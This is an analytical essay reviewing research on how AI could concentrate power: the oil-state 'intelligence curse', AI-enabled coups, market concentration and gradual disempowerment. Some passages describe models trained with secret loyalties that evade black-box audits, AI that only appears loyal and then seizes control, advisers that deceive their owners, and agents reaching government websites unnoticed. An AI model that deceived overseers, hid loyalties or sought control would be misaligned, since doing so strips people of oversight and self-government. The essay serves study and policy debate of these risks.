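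How far a government that spends on welfare falls behind its rivals depends on how rich AI makes it. If its revenue grew tenfold, a welfare budget that took 40% of revenue would take 4%. That might be a tolerable handicap, and fairly little goodwill among the powerful might be enough to keep the budget funded. Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor rivalry has a natural stopping point, and that international tension has risen in the richest period in history. Both points are true, but they don't show that 4% would be too much to spend.

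### What happened in oil states

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had one autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained in abject poverty. Drago and Laine take this comparison from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), a study of why some oil-rich rulers are generous.

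They attribute Oman's investment in its people to fear of revolution. After oil was discovered in the 1960s, Sultan Said behaved as the resource curse predicts. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. By 1970, Marxist rebels were gaining ground, and a second movement was organising in the cities. Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help and began building schools and clinics within days. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil revenue paid for this and for continued heavy spending on the army, and Qaboos had defeated the rebels by 1976.

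Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on countries around the world. In oil-rich states where a movement seriously threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in a comparison group without such a threat. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country. The result also held only for left-wing movements, and it disappeared when they looked at mineral income or foreign aid instead of oil, which is a reason for caution about extending it to AI.

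Drago and Laine don't think revolt would solve the problem, because the underlying incentive remains, a ruler can take back concessions once the danger has passed, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could make uprisings hopeless. Oman is evidence against the second objection. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government still provides generous services. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare lasts partly because cutting it would give opponents something to rally around. The third objection is much stronger than the others, because if AI made opposition harmless, welfare might lose that protection.

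This evidence also lacks the comparison that the intelligence curse argument depends on. Eibl and Hertog state that they did not test whether unthreatened oil states provide less welfare than countries without oil. Drago and Laine quote their expectation that oil states will, other things being equal, enrich a small elite and provide little welfare, but that expectation was a theoretical starting point.

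For the effect of oil on democracy, the essays rely on *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019), a study of twelve developing countries. It compared each country's democracy score with a weighted average of other countries' scores that had matched it in earlier years. After oil discoveries peaked and the rate of new finds began to decline, democracy scores ended up 8% lower on average than in the comparison. Six countries did significantly worse in the long run. India and Colombia, the only two with strong democracies beforehand, showed no significant effect.

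Drago and Laine summarise this as most states becoming less democratic after discovering oil, which isn't quite right because Viet Nam's score did not change. It counts as a loss because its artificial twin became more democratic. About two thirds of that twin consists of Bulgaria and Mali, which both held free elections in the early 1990s, Bulgaria after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Viet Nam's one-party government may have survived for reasons unrelated to oil. Two countries are also weak evidence for the reassuring half of the finding, that strong democracies are safe.

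Norway is the usual example of a democracy that escaped the resource curse, but it was not in the sample. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who warns that other countries can't easily copy Norway because it had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy and an active press long before it had oil. Norway shows that a good government can handle a windfall, but it has never been a state that could do without its workers. If oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, much of the other 70% comes from people who work.

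### Whether the resource curse exists

Some researchers doubt that oil does the damage. A corrupt country with oil may be corrupt for reasons that existed long before it produced oil. It may also depend on oil because war and bad government have driven out other industries. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) reports that Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argue for this second explanation and find that abundant resources go together with faster growth and better institutions. Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has $24 trillion of minerals and extreme poverty, fits either account. In the passage they quote, the World Bank blames conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

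Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), criticised earlier studies for comparing different countries over short periods, which can make lasting national differences look like effects of oil. They used data from 1800 to 2006 and controlled for each country's fixed characteristics. According to a reply by Andersen and Ross, they found no evidence of a resource curse. Ross's review of the wider literature, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), instead found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

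The intelligence curse argument relies on the claims that oil helps autocrats stay in power and that it makes ordinary people worse off than they would otherwise have been. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Many studies compare oil states with other countries of the same income per head. But oil inflates that income, so these studies compare a country that would have been poor without oil with one that grew rich through industry, and the oil state's schools and hospitals look bad. Eibl and Hertog note that the few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources *improve* health and education.

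### How far AI resembles oil

Drago and Laine think that AI would be worse than oil, mainly because it won't run out. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries, and has loosened some restrictions on women in the process, partly because it expects the world to buy less oil one day. A state that got its income from AI would have no such reason to diversify. Oil states also still need people as soldiers, police and officials. AI and robots could eventually fill those posts, and then there would be nobody in them who could refuse an order.

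Masi and Ricciuti, however, suggest that rulers tighten their grip on power because they see that the oil will dwindle and want to keep what remains for themselves. If this explains the loss of democracy, a source of income that never ran out would remove the motive.

Most of the countries in the standard examples were also poor, and few were democratic, before they found oil. Their rulers never built the schools. Governments in France or Canada would have to close existing schools against the wishes of people who can vote, and the persistence of welfare in Oman suggests that this is harder than never building them. Unlike an oil field, which keeps most of its value if its owner does nothing, an AI model can be overtaken by a competitor within months. Competition between developers could pass much of the gain on to customers as lower prices, which would weaken the owners of AI models but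 do little for people who had no income to spend.

### Avert, diffuse, democratise

One part of Drago and Laine's three-part programme, "Avert", is to prevent AI catastrophes without putting AI under central control. They want governments to fund defensive technology as the American programme Operation Warp Speed funded Covid vaccines. Laboratories that make DNA to order would screen customers' requests, cities would monitor sewage for new pathogens, and AI would rewrite old, insecure software. They also support research on alignment and on "AI control", which tries to contain systems that may be misaligned.

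Part of the reason is that frightened governments might lock AI down after a disaster, and a government that alone controlled AI would need its citizens least of all. Drago and Laine therefore oppose two measures others have proposed for safety: a single national AI project and a global body that could forbid the training of new models. They argue that technical safety work protects people's economic power, while some safety policies threaten it. Their case against a national project is convincing, but their case against a pause on training is weaker, because a state that has stopped AI development has no new AI income and still depends on its workers.

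"Diffuse" means spreading AI widely. For now, developers should build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them. Small businesses should be able to adapt models to their local knowledge and run them on their own hardware, and open-weight models should keep prices down. In 2025, Drago and Laine admired Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has since bought Cursor, so a tool that helps individuals can still end up owned by a very large company. Drago and Laine were also reassured by a trend suggesting that AI was almost seven years from doing month-long software tasks reliably, though they thought breakthroughs would probably shorten this. As of late 2026, models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

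Drago and Laine accept that people's advantage will eventually fade. Each person would then live on the earnings of AI agents that closely matched his or her own judgement and taste. It is hard to see why a company would hire such an agent if a generic one did the job as well for less. The plan could work as long as the owner's judgement adds something. After that, the income would have to come from some legal privilege, and people would be relying on politics again. Drago and Laine propose one such rule, a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards.

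"Democratise" refers to political measures such as campaign finance reform, stricter anti-corruption laws, faster courts and legislatures, and AI tools that track lobbying or give politicians detailed information about what voters want. Governments should also prepare to support people whose work has lost its value, for example with public stakes in automated companies or a constitutional right to basic necessities. If leaders lose interest in people as AI income grows, people have to win these protections while leaders still need people. Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone could resist the incentives for long, and want diffusion to provide more time.

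### Whether misaligned AI would come first

Some readers of the essays thought the curse would never have time to take effect. They argued that AI able to do every job could also do the jobs in companies capable of making weapons or dangerous pathogens, so AI would already be dangerous by the time the economy ran without people. They expected developers to keep pushing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with very little understanding of how their systems work, and to lose control of one, after which unemployment would hardly matter.

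The two authors agreed that AI able to run the whole economy would be dangerous. They said their argument doesn't assume that progress stops there, since jobs don't come back when AI gets smarter. But misaligned superintelligence may not come first, and they thought it would be shameful if nobody had prepared for that case. If, for illustration, there is a 40% chance that such a catastrophe comes first, the curse still matters in the other 60% of cases. To dismiss the curse, someone would have to believe that early catastrophe is nearly certain, or show that work on the curse takes people away from something more useful.

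Korinek and Suh's model of wages strengthens the objection. If wages hold up until machines can do every task, states will have good reason to invest in people until then, and the curse would begin just when AI is most dangerous. If wages collapse earlier, which the model also allows, there could be years when most people have lost their economic value but AI is still too weak to take over.

Others objected that economic incentives act too slowly, and that if humanity loses control without misaligned AI, the cause is more likely to be an AI-enabled coup, propaganda or lobbying, which need different remedies. The oil evidence gives them some support. In Cameroon the gap in democracy did not widen considerably until five years after the peak of discoveries, and Masi and Ricciuti found that in most cases the damage grew with time. Proponents replied that calendar time may not be what matters,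 because incentives work through competition and AI could speed competition up. They also argued that coups and lobbying become easier when nobody needs the population's work. The second reply is better, because a population that can't strike is certainly less of an obstacle to a coup, while faster competition between companies would not by itself make a parliament cut school budgets sooner.

Much of the dispute depends on how fast AI will improve. Drago and Laine expect progress to accelerate gradually, with slow robotics holding back the physical economy and no single company or country far ahead. They could not rule out the much faster progress in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Readers who prioritize misalignment expect a transition closer to that scenario, which would also leave little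 time for slow economic effects.

The advice to spread AI widely depends on the same assumption, as Drago and Laine acknowledge in a footnote. If a rogue system could improve itself so quickly that nobody could resist it, the priority would be never to create one, which favours having few developers under strict control. If it improved more slowly, a world where capable AI is widespread would be much harder for it to overpower.

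## How control of AI could become control of a state

Some critics of the intelligence curse expected a coup sooner than slow neglect. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how one might happen. They observe that nobody has ever seized a state alone, because a usurper needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the ministries running. If AI can do those jobs, a very small group could seize power without soldiers or officials, even in an established democracy.

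### Why usurpers have needed help

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces refused to storm the parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days, without a military defeat, because too few people obeyed the plotters.

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball (2026) extends the point to ordinary government. Ball runs a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, though the views in it are his own. Like Drago and Laine, he thinks data centres could replace people as the state's source of revenue. He adds that autonomous weapons could soon replace people as its source of force. He considers this kind of risk the most serious in the long run.

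A private company can take over a country even without AI. In *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column, Gautam Mukunda (2026) compares today's AI developers with the British East India Company. The Company had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, and it raised taxes in Bengal during a famine that killed at least a million people. Britain took over its land and army only after the Indian uprising of 1857. Mukunda tells the story as a warning about corporate power. It also supports the premise of *AI-Enabled Coups*, because the uprising began as a mutiny among the Company's own soldiers, and machines would not have mutinied.

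### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

A coup could come from within an existing government. A president or general could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems and make sure that the systems obey one person. The replacement would be easy to justify if the systems were cheaper and faster. As Drago and Laine also warned, nobody would then be left to refuse an order. No state has come close to automating its forces this far. But Mukunda describes a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. In that case the refusal came from a supplier, which a government can replace much more easily than an army.

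Another route is a hidden loyalty, where someone inside an AI company trains a model to secretly serve them. If the model passes its safety tests and the army or the civil service adopts it, it could act for that person when an opportunity arises. If AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty could also pass to later models.

This route now has some experimental evidence. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models of three sizes to have secret loyalties. They then tried to detect the loyalties from the models' outputs alone, with five different levels of access and information. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model was supposed to serve, but it remained low overall. Checks of the training data, by contrast, reliably found the planted examples. That is reassuring only if the person doing the checking is honest.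 In the scenario that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, the culprit may run the company that holds the data. (The experiment also says little about whether a narrow loyalty could carry a plot through months of real events.)

The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest AI systems, which a few people at a company or in a government could use to design weapons, break into computers, plan strategy or persuade the public. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart. But if AI takes over AI research and speeds it up, those few months will contain far more progress. If research ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the usual pace. The police and the army might then have to rely on the leading developer's AI to protect them from that same AI.

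Exclusive access has already occurred in a mild form. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* (2026) describes how Anthropic delayed the wide release of its model Mythos because it was so good at hacking. The company planned to find and fix flaws in critical software first. The delay was a sensible precaution, but it also left one firm with a capability that most of the world lacked.

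Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to forbid their systems from helping with a coup, audit them for secret loyalties, and share the strongest ones with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee the companies more closely, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Cotra proposes that companies train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. She would also require companies to sell any model they use internally. If applied strictly, that rule would have put Mythos on the market before anyone had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

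### From revenue to force

Economic concentration could contribute to a seizure of power in several steps. An AI company spends its revenue on computing power, which it uses to build stronger models that bring in more revenue. It spends some of the money on politics. Governments come to depend on its systems, first in offices and then in the armed forces, until whoever controls the systems can give the orders. There is less evidence for the later steps than for the earlier ones.

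Mukunda reports that AI billionaires put more than $29 million into one Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. But people connected with OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic backed different candidates, so some of the spending presumably offset the rest. The East India Company was far better placed to influence lawmakers, since nearly a quarter of members of the House of Commons in the 1770s held its shares or took its money.

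Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has warned that personal fortunes in the trillions would bring outsize political influence. Amodei and his six cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026). This would shrink their fortunes but would not affect who controls Anthropic's models, which matter more than wealth for a coup.

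States already work through private software. *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* (Sharma and Monalisa, 2026) points to Palantir, which sells operational systems for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. Militaries have also begun to use general AI models. OpenAI signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in 2025, a tiny sum next to an annual defence budget of more than $800 billion. None of this shows that governments have lost the ability to switch suppliers or overrule them. The last step, in which armed machines carry out a seizure of power, has no precedent.

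Governments also have strong reasons to stop a company that threatens them. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. These numbers are mostly guesses, as nonplus admits, but the reasoning behind the ranking is good, so a rich AI company is probably more dangerous working with a president than against one.

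### Whether the AI market is concentrating

The chain begins with a few firms getting far ahead of the rest, and the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. By the end of November 2026 its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though that rate had hardly grown in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the quarter's revenue.

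Some legal scholars expect market concentration because they think AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Tejas Narechania has argued that training a model costs a lot while each answer costs little, and that a popular product collects data that make it better and still more popular. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman add that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies.

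Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs little compared with the size of the market. They imagine a firm that spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users, and earns more than $10 billion. If two firms trained their own models and split the customers, they would spend $7 billion between them instead of $6 billion. This market still fits the strict definition of a natural monopoly, because one firm can serve it for less than two can. But a second firm could pay for its own training and still make a profit, which is what matters for competition.

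Followers also catch up cheaply. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing power. If using ten times as much computing power cuts a model's error by 11%, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error only about 12% higher. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Open-weight models have tended to match the leading models after about six months, and in late 2026 the best of them are still only some months behind.

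Prices have fallen accordingly. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* finds no lasting market power in AI so far.

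In April 2026, however, a Noahpinion essay described a market dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI, and argued that competition from cheap followers might not restrain them. In cybersecurity, a defender whose AI is six months behind the attacker's may lose, so banks would pay almost anything for the best model. The same could be true of trading, litigation and fraud prevention. This is a good objection to averaging over the whole market, and it applies even more strongly to war. The duopoly did not last, though. By October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first.

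Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis and accept that those markets look considerably more concentrated. Their own scenario for 2045 also gives reason to doubt that competition between AI companies would protect against a coup. In it, four AI companies each have yearly revenue of $10 trillion, and together they have automated about 6% of a much larger world economy. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, and they have no market power in the economist's sense, but Goldstein and Salib still describe them as immensely powerful. An army that runs on one company's models depends on that company even if competition keeps its prices low.

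### What else would have to fail

Even a true monopoly would be a long way from a catastrophe. Standard Oil once refined most of America's oil, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. Handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people if they can still revise the arrangement, so the outcome is existential only if recovery also fails.

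Anyone who claims that an AI-enabled coup would be permanent has to explain why courts, voters, rival companies and other countries would all fail to stop it, and then why the new regime would never end. Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, the inner circle splits or the army changes sides. AI soldiers would remove the risk of the army changing sides, and AI surveillance might help prevent a split in the inner circle. Succession would remain a problem unless the ruler also used AI to keep the regime's policies in place after the ruler's death. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's explanation of how a small group could take power is much more convincing than any explanation so far of why that group could never lose it. A regime that lasted only thirty years would still be a disaster, and a good reason to take precautions.

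### Rule by a few people compared with rule by AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a note he labels as rough, Davidson (2025) tentatively prefers a misaligned AI to a human tyrant, though most people would probably choose the tyrant. He expects the average AI to have better values than the average person, because developers train AI to be kind and honest and can watch it closely, while evolution often favored selfishness in people.

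Davidson points out that the comparison should be between the kinds of people and AIs that would actually seize power, rather than between average ones. A person who seizes power is likely to be unusually ruthless, and may be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that does so has not accepted human control, so its training must have failed in at least that respect, but Davidson thinks its other values might have survived. For example, a system could take over because it cares about human welfare.

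Davidson himself gives the best reason to doubt that human takeover would be worse than AI takeover. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. A system that learned drives from this training, such as a drive to finish on time or avoid unnecessary steps, might fill the future with things of no value to anyone. A human ruler would at least have human tastes, and might have little reason to keep hurting people once in secure control. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people on the forum had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better. Nobody has data on either kind of takeover, so I would not use the comparison to decide which risk gets more money.

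A coup carried out with AI may also become a takeover by the AI itself. Plotters who replace soldiers and officials with AI remove the people who could have kept it in check. If the AI only appeared loyal, the coup would put it, rather than the plotters, in control of the state.

A seizure of power by people would often give more warning than a takeover by AI. A leader who wants an obedient AI workforce has to dismiss officials, sign contracts and change the rules of command, and journalists and courts can see most of this. But an AI with a hidden loyalty gives almost no outward sign of it, much like a misaligned model that behaves well during tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover, because misuse depends on who has access to AI, what else they own and who is watching them. By assumption, nobody could stop a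 sufficiently powerful system that set out to disempower humanity once its developers had released it.

### Whether better alignment makes misuse more dangerous

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that reducing misalignment can increase the danger from people. An AI aligned in Christiano's narrow sense would help an operator who wanted to overthrow the government, while a would-be dictator could not carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores instructions or pursues other goals.

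Whether aligning AI makes it easier to misuse depends on whose interests it serves. An AI that served everyone it could harm would not harm some of them on behalf of whoever controls it, so the idea of alignment does not itself force a choice between misalignment and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the problem is the methods used to align AI, which work for whoever applies them. Developers can reward a model for the answers that people prefer. They can also use representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, to make it more or less honest. If a model refuses to help with a coup, a developer can train the refusal away at little cost.

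They also distinguish between an AI that permanently keeps the goals it was given and one that follows its controllers when they change their minds. An AI permanently committed to lawful government would be of little use to someone trying to seize power, but its developers could not easily correct a mistake in its goals. Many safety researchers therefore want AI to accept correction, but a system that accepts correction from its developers will also accept new goals from them.

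All this makes it plausible that alignment research raises the risk of misuse, but that doesn't mean it raises the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned AI would take over in half of all cases, and that aligned AI would let somebody seize power in a fifth.

| Chance that AI is aligned | Takeover by AI | Seizure by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| 80% | 10% | 16% | 26% |

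The world is still safer, even though the danger from people has grown by more than half. If the disasters are equally bad, better alignment reduces the total risk as long as aligned AI is less likely to end in disaster than misaligned AI. The 23% guess by nonplus is for aligned AI, so anyone who thinks the risk with misaligned AI is higher should still want alignment to succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend combining alignment with better governance and with methods that limit what AI can do even when it is misaligned. They discuss only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative.

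### Safeguards that help with both dangers, and some that conflict

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about laws and institutions than about training methods. Independent risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm could reduce both dangers, whereas other measures help with one but may worsen the other.

| Measure | Effect on a seizure by people | Effect on a takeover by AI |
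|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models and training data | May reveal hidden loyalties | May reveal other hidden goals |
| Several suppliers for army and government | Prevents one company from commanding everything | Helps unless the systems share a flaw or cooperate |
| Several developers at the same level | Prevents exclusive access | Leaves each developer less time for safety work |
| Open weights | Spread capability more widely | Make a dangerous model impossible to withdraw |

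Cotra stresses that keeping several developers level conflicts with safety, because a developer with rivals close behind cannot pause for safety work without risking its lead. A joint slowdown would ease that pressure without leaving one company far ahead.

Outside audits have no such drawback, but they need an auditor who does not answer to the company. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that in mid-2026 its agents had accessed websites of two US government bodies without the company noticing. A company that can miss its agents' accidental actions could also miss actions that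 an executive secretly ordered.

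## The argument that humanity could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control of its future even if nobody wants that and no AI system seeks power. Companies, governments and ordinary people would keep replacing human work and judgement with AI because it was better or cheaper. Each replacement might be reasonable, but together they could leave people unable to influence the economy, the state or their own culture. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse mostly leaves a small elite in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues think that the elite could lose its influence too.

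### Six claims about why institutions serve people

Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
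3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some conduct that is bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

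A customer who boycotts a coffee brand because of how it treats farmers is using explicit influence. She also has implicit influence when she buys coffee. Farmers, sailors and baristas supply it because they earn a living that way, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay for it because she earns money by doing something useful for someone else. Kulveit and colleagues think that most of people's influence over the economy is implicit, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

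People whose labour is needed can still be treated terribly. Plantation owners, for example, depended completely on the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have produced appalling results while relying on human labour. They claim only that this reliance limits how bad the results can get, because a system that fails to support basic human needs eventually collapses. A defender of the paper added in a discussion of it that even terrible governments have mostly not killed a large fraction of their citizens. The Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of Cambodia's population while relying on the rest to grow rice, so the limit is loose, but losing it would still be worrying.

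### Why companies would hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on companies to adopt AI, including competition, the ease of copying AI, and regulation that favours it. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat one that waits for a manager to approve each choice. A new human specialist takes years to train, while another copy of a model takes only computing power. Employers of people also have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI.

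The remaining pressure comes from expectations, which can be partly self-fulfilling. If students expect AI to replace translators, fewer of them will study translation. Translators then become scarce, so publishers have more reason to use AI, even if it isn't quite good enough yet.

These pressures would be stronger for some decisions than for others. A retailer that changes thousands of prices every minute can't ask a person about each one, but an airline that buys new aircraft once every few years loses almost nothing if its board takes a week to decide. People might therefore keep making the rare, large decisions long after they have given up the frequent, small ones. That would slow the loss of human influence, unless the small decisions together matter more than the large ones or AI also prepares everything the board reads.

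### Richer people with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. US consumers currently account for about 70% of spending. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which households spend 70. If AI raises output to 2,000 and households spend 140, they spend twice as much as before, but their share has fallen to 7%. The other 93% goes to data centres, power stations and trade between companies that AI runs, and much of it may serve no human purpose.

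In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Producers might stop making some goods for people because selling to machines would be more profitable. Entertainment could still be almost free, so someone might have endless virtual worlds to explore but be unable to afford a flat.

The relative form doesn't automatically turn into the absolute one. The households in the example can buy more than before unless the prices of what they need have more than doubled. Whether that happens depends on how scarce land and energy become, and on whether households can still use the state to secure a supply of both.

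Kulveit and colleagues think that even people living comfortably would suffer an enormous loss if humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends. In Bales's terms, these people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Sienicki and Sienicki also accept that people could remain numerous and prosperous after an existential catastrophe of this kind, but they add the condition that recovery must be impossible. The households with 7% of spending don't meet that condition if they can still vote to tax the other 93%.

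### How culture and the state could make it worse

The argument therefore extends beyond the economy to culture, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as something that evolves, with ideas and customs competing to spread. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, have nearly died out. If AI systems could spread and develop ideas among themselves, an ideology hostile to human life could thrive without any human followers.

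A small, mostly harmless example of a cultural pattern spreading through AI began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for other models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, later showed similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The pattern still needed people to spread it, because they posted the conversations.

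AI could end states' dependence on taxes and soldiers, and it might also draft laws, interpret them and advise politicians on which to pass. Elections would continue, but if the laws became too complex for anyone to follow without AI, voters and even ministers would choose between options they couldn't really judge.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can spread the damage, even though people usually expect the systems to restrain one another, as when a government regulates an industry. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies and their customers could do the same to make it easier to replace people.

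A remedy in one system may also increase reliance on another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on the state just when it needs them less. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. More direct democracy would give citizens more control over the state, but it would also expose the state more to AI's effects on culture. These remedies can still help, but anyone who relies on the state to solve the economic problem has to explain what will keep the state serving people's interests.

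Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, AI delegates that represent people's interests, and rules that require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI ownership of assets. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Most of the later dispute is about whether such alignment would be enough.

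### An earlier version in which alignment fails

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar slow decline, which he calls "going out with a whimper". Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping the ones that score well, so it suits goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is much better at finding ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than at helping Bob decide whether he should, because nobody can quickly score that decision.

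As AI becomes more capable, society gets better and better at pursuing the measurable substitutes for what people want. Police forces reduce the number of reported crimes, eventually by suppressing complaints. Companies increase profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only make them believe that they have changed it. People may notice that something is wrong and push for reform, but they no longer understand the system well enough to direct the reform. (Christiano also describes a more sudden ending, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis.)

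Christiano presents these as the most important problems if researchers fail to solve intent alignment. An adviser who deceives an investor, for example, is not trying to do what the investor wants. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that humanity could lose its influence even if every AI system followed its instructions.

### Davidson's objection that some people would keep their power

Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that this extra step works. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), he argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment has been solved are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

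His main reason is that people would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition would probably keep those wages low. Suppose an AI worker costs $10 a day to run and earns $50. Running more copies would be profitable until the daily wage fell to nearly $10, so the AI workers would have almost nothing to save or invest. If their wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax those wages. Aligned AI could also invest on its owners' behalf, so the owners would not need to be clever to keep up.

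Owners with money would still influence culture, because they would choose what to buy even if AI produced nearly everything. Davidson expects that people who fell for addictive or harmful content would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were doing well. As for the state, a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If they had truthful, superhumanly capable advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose everything through their rivalry, which would give them a strong reason to stop competing.

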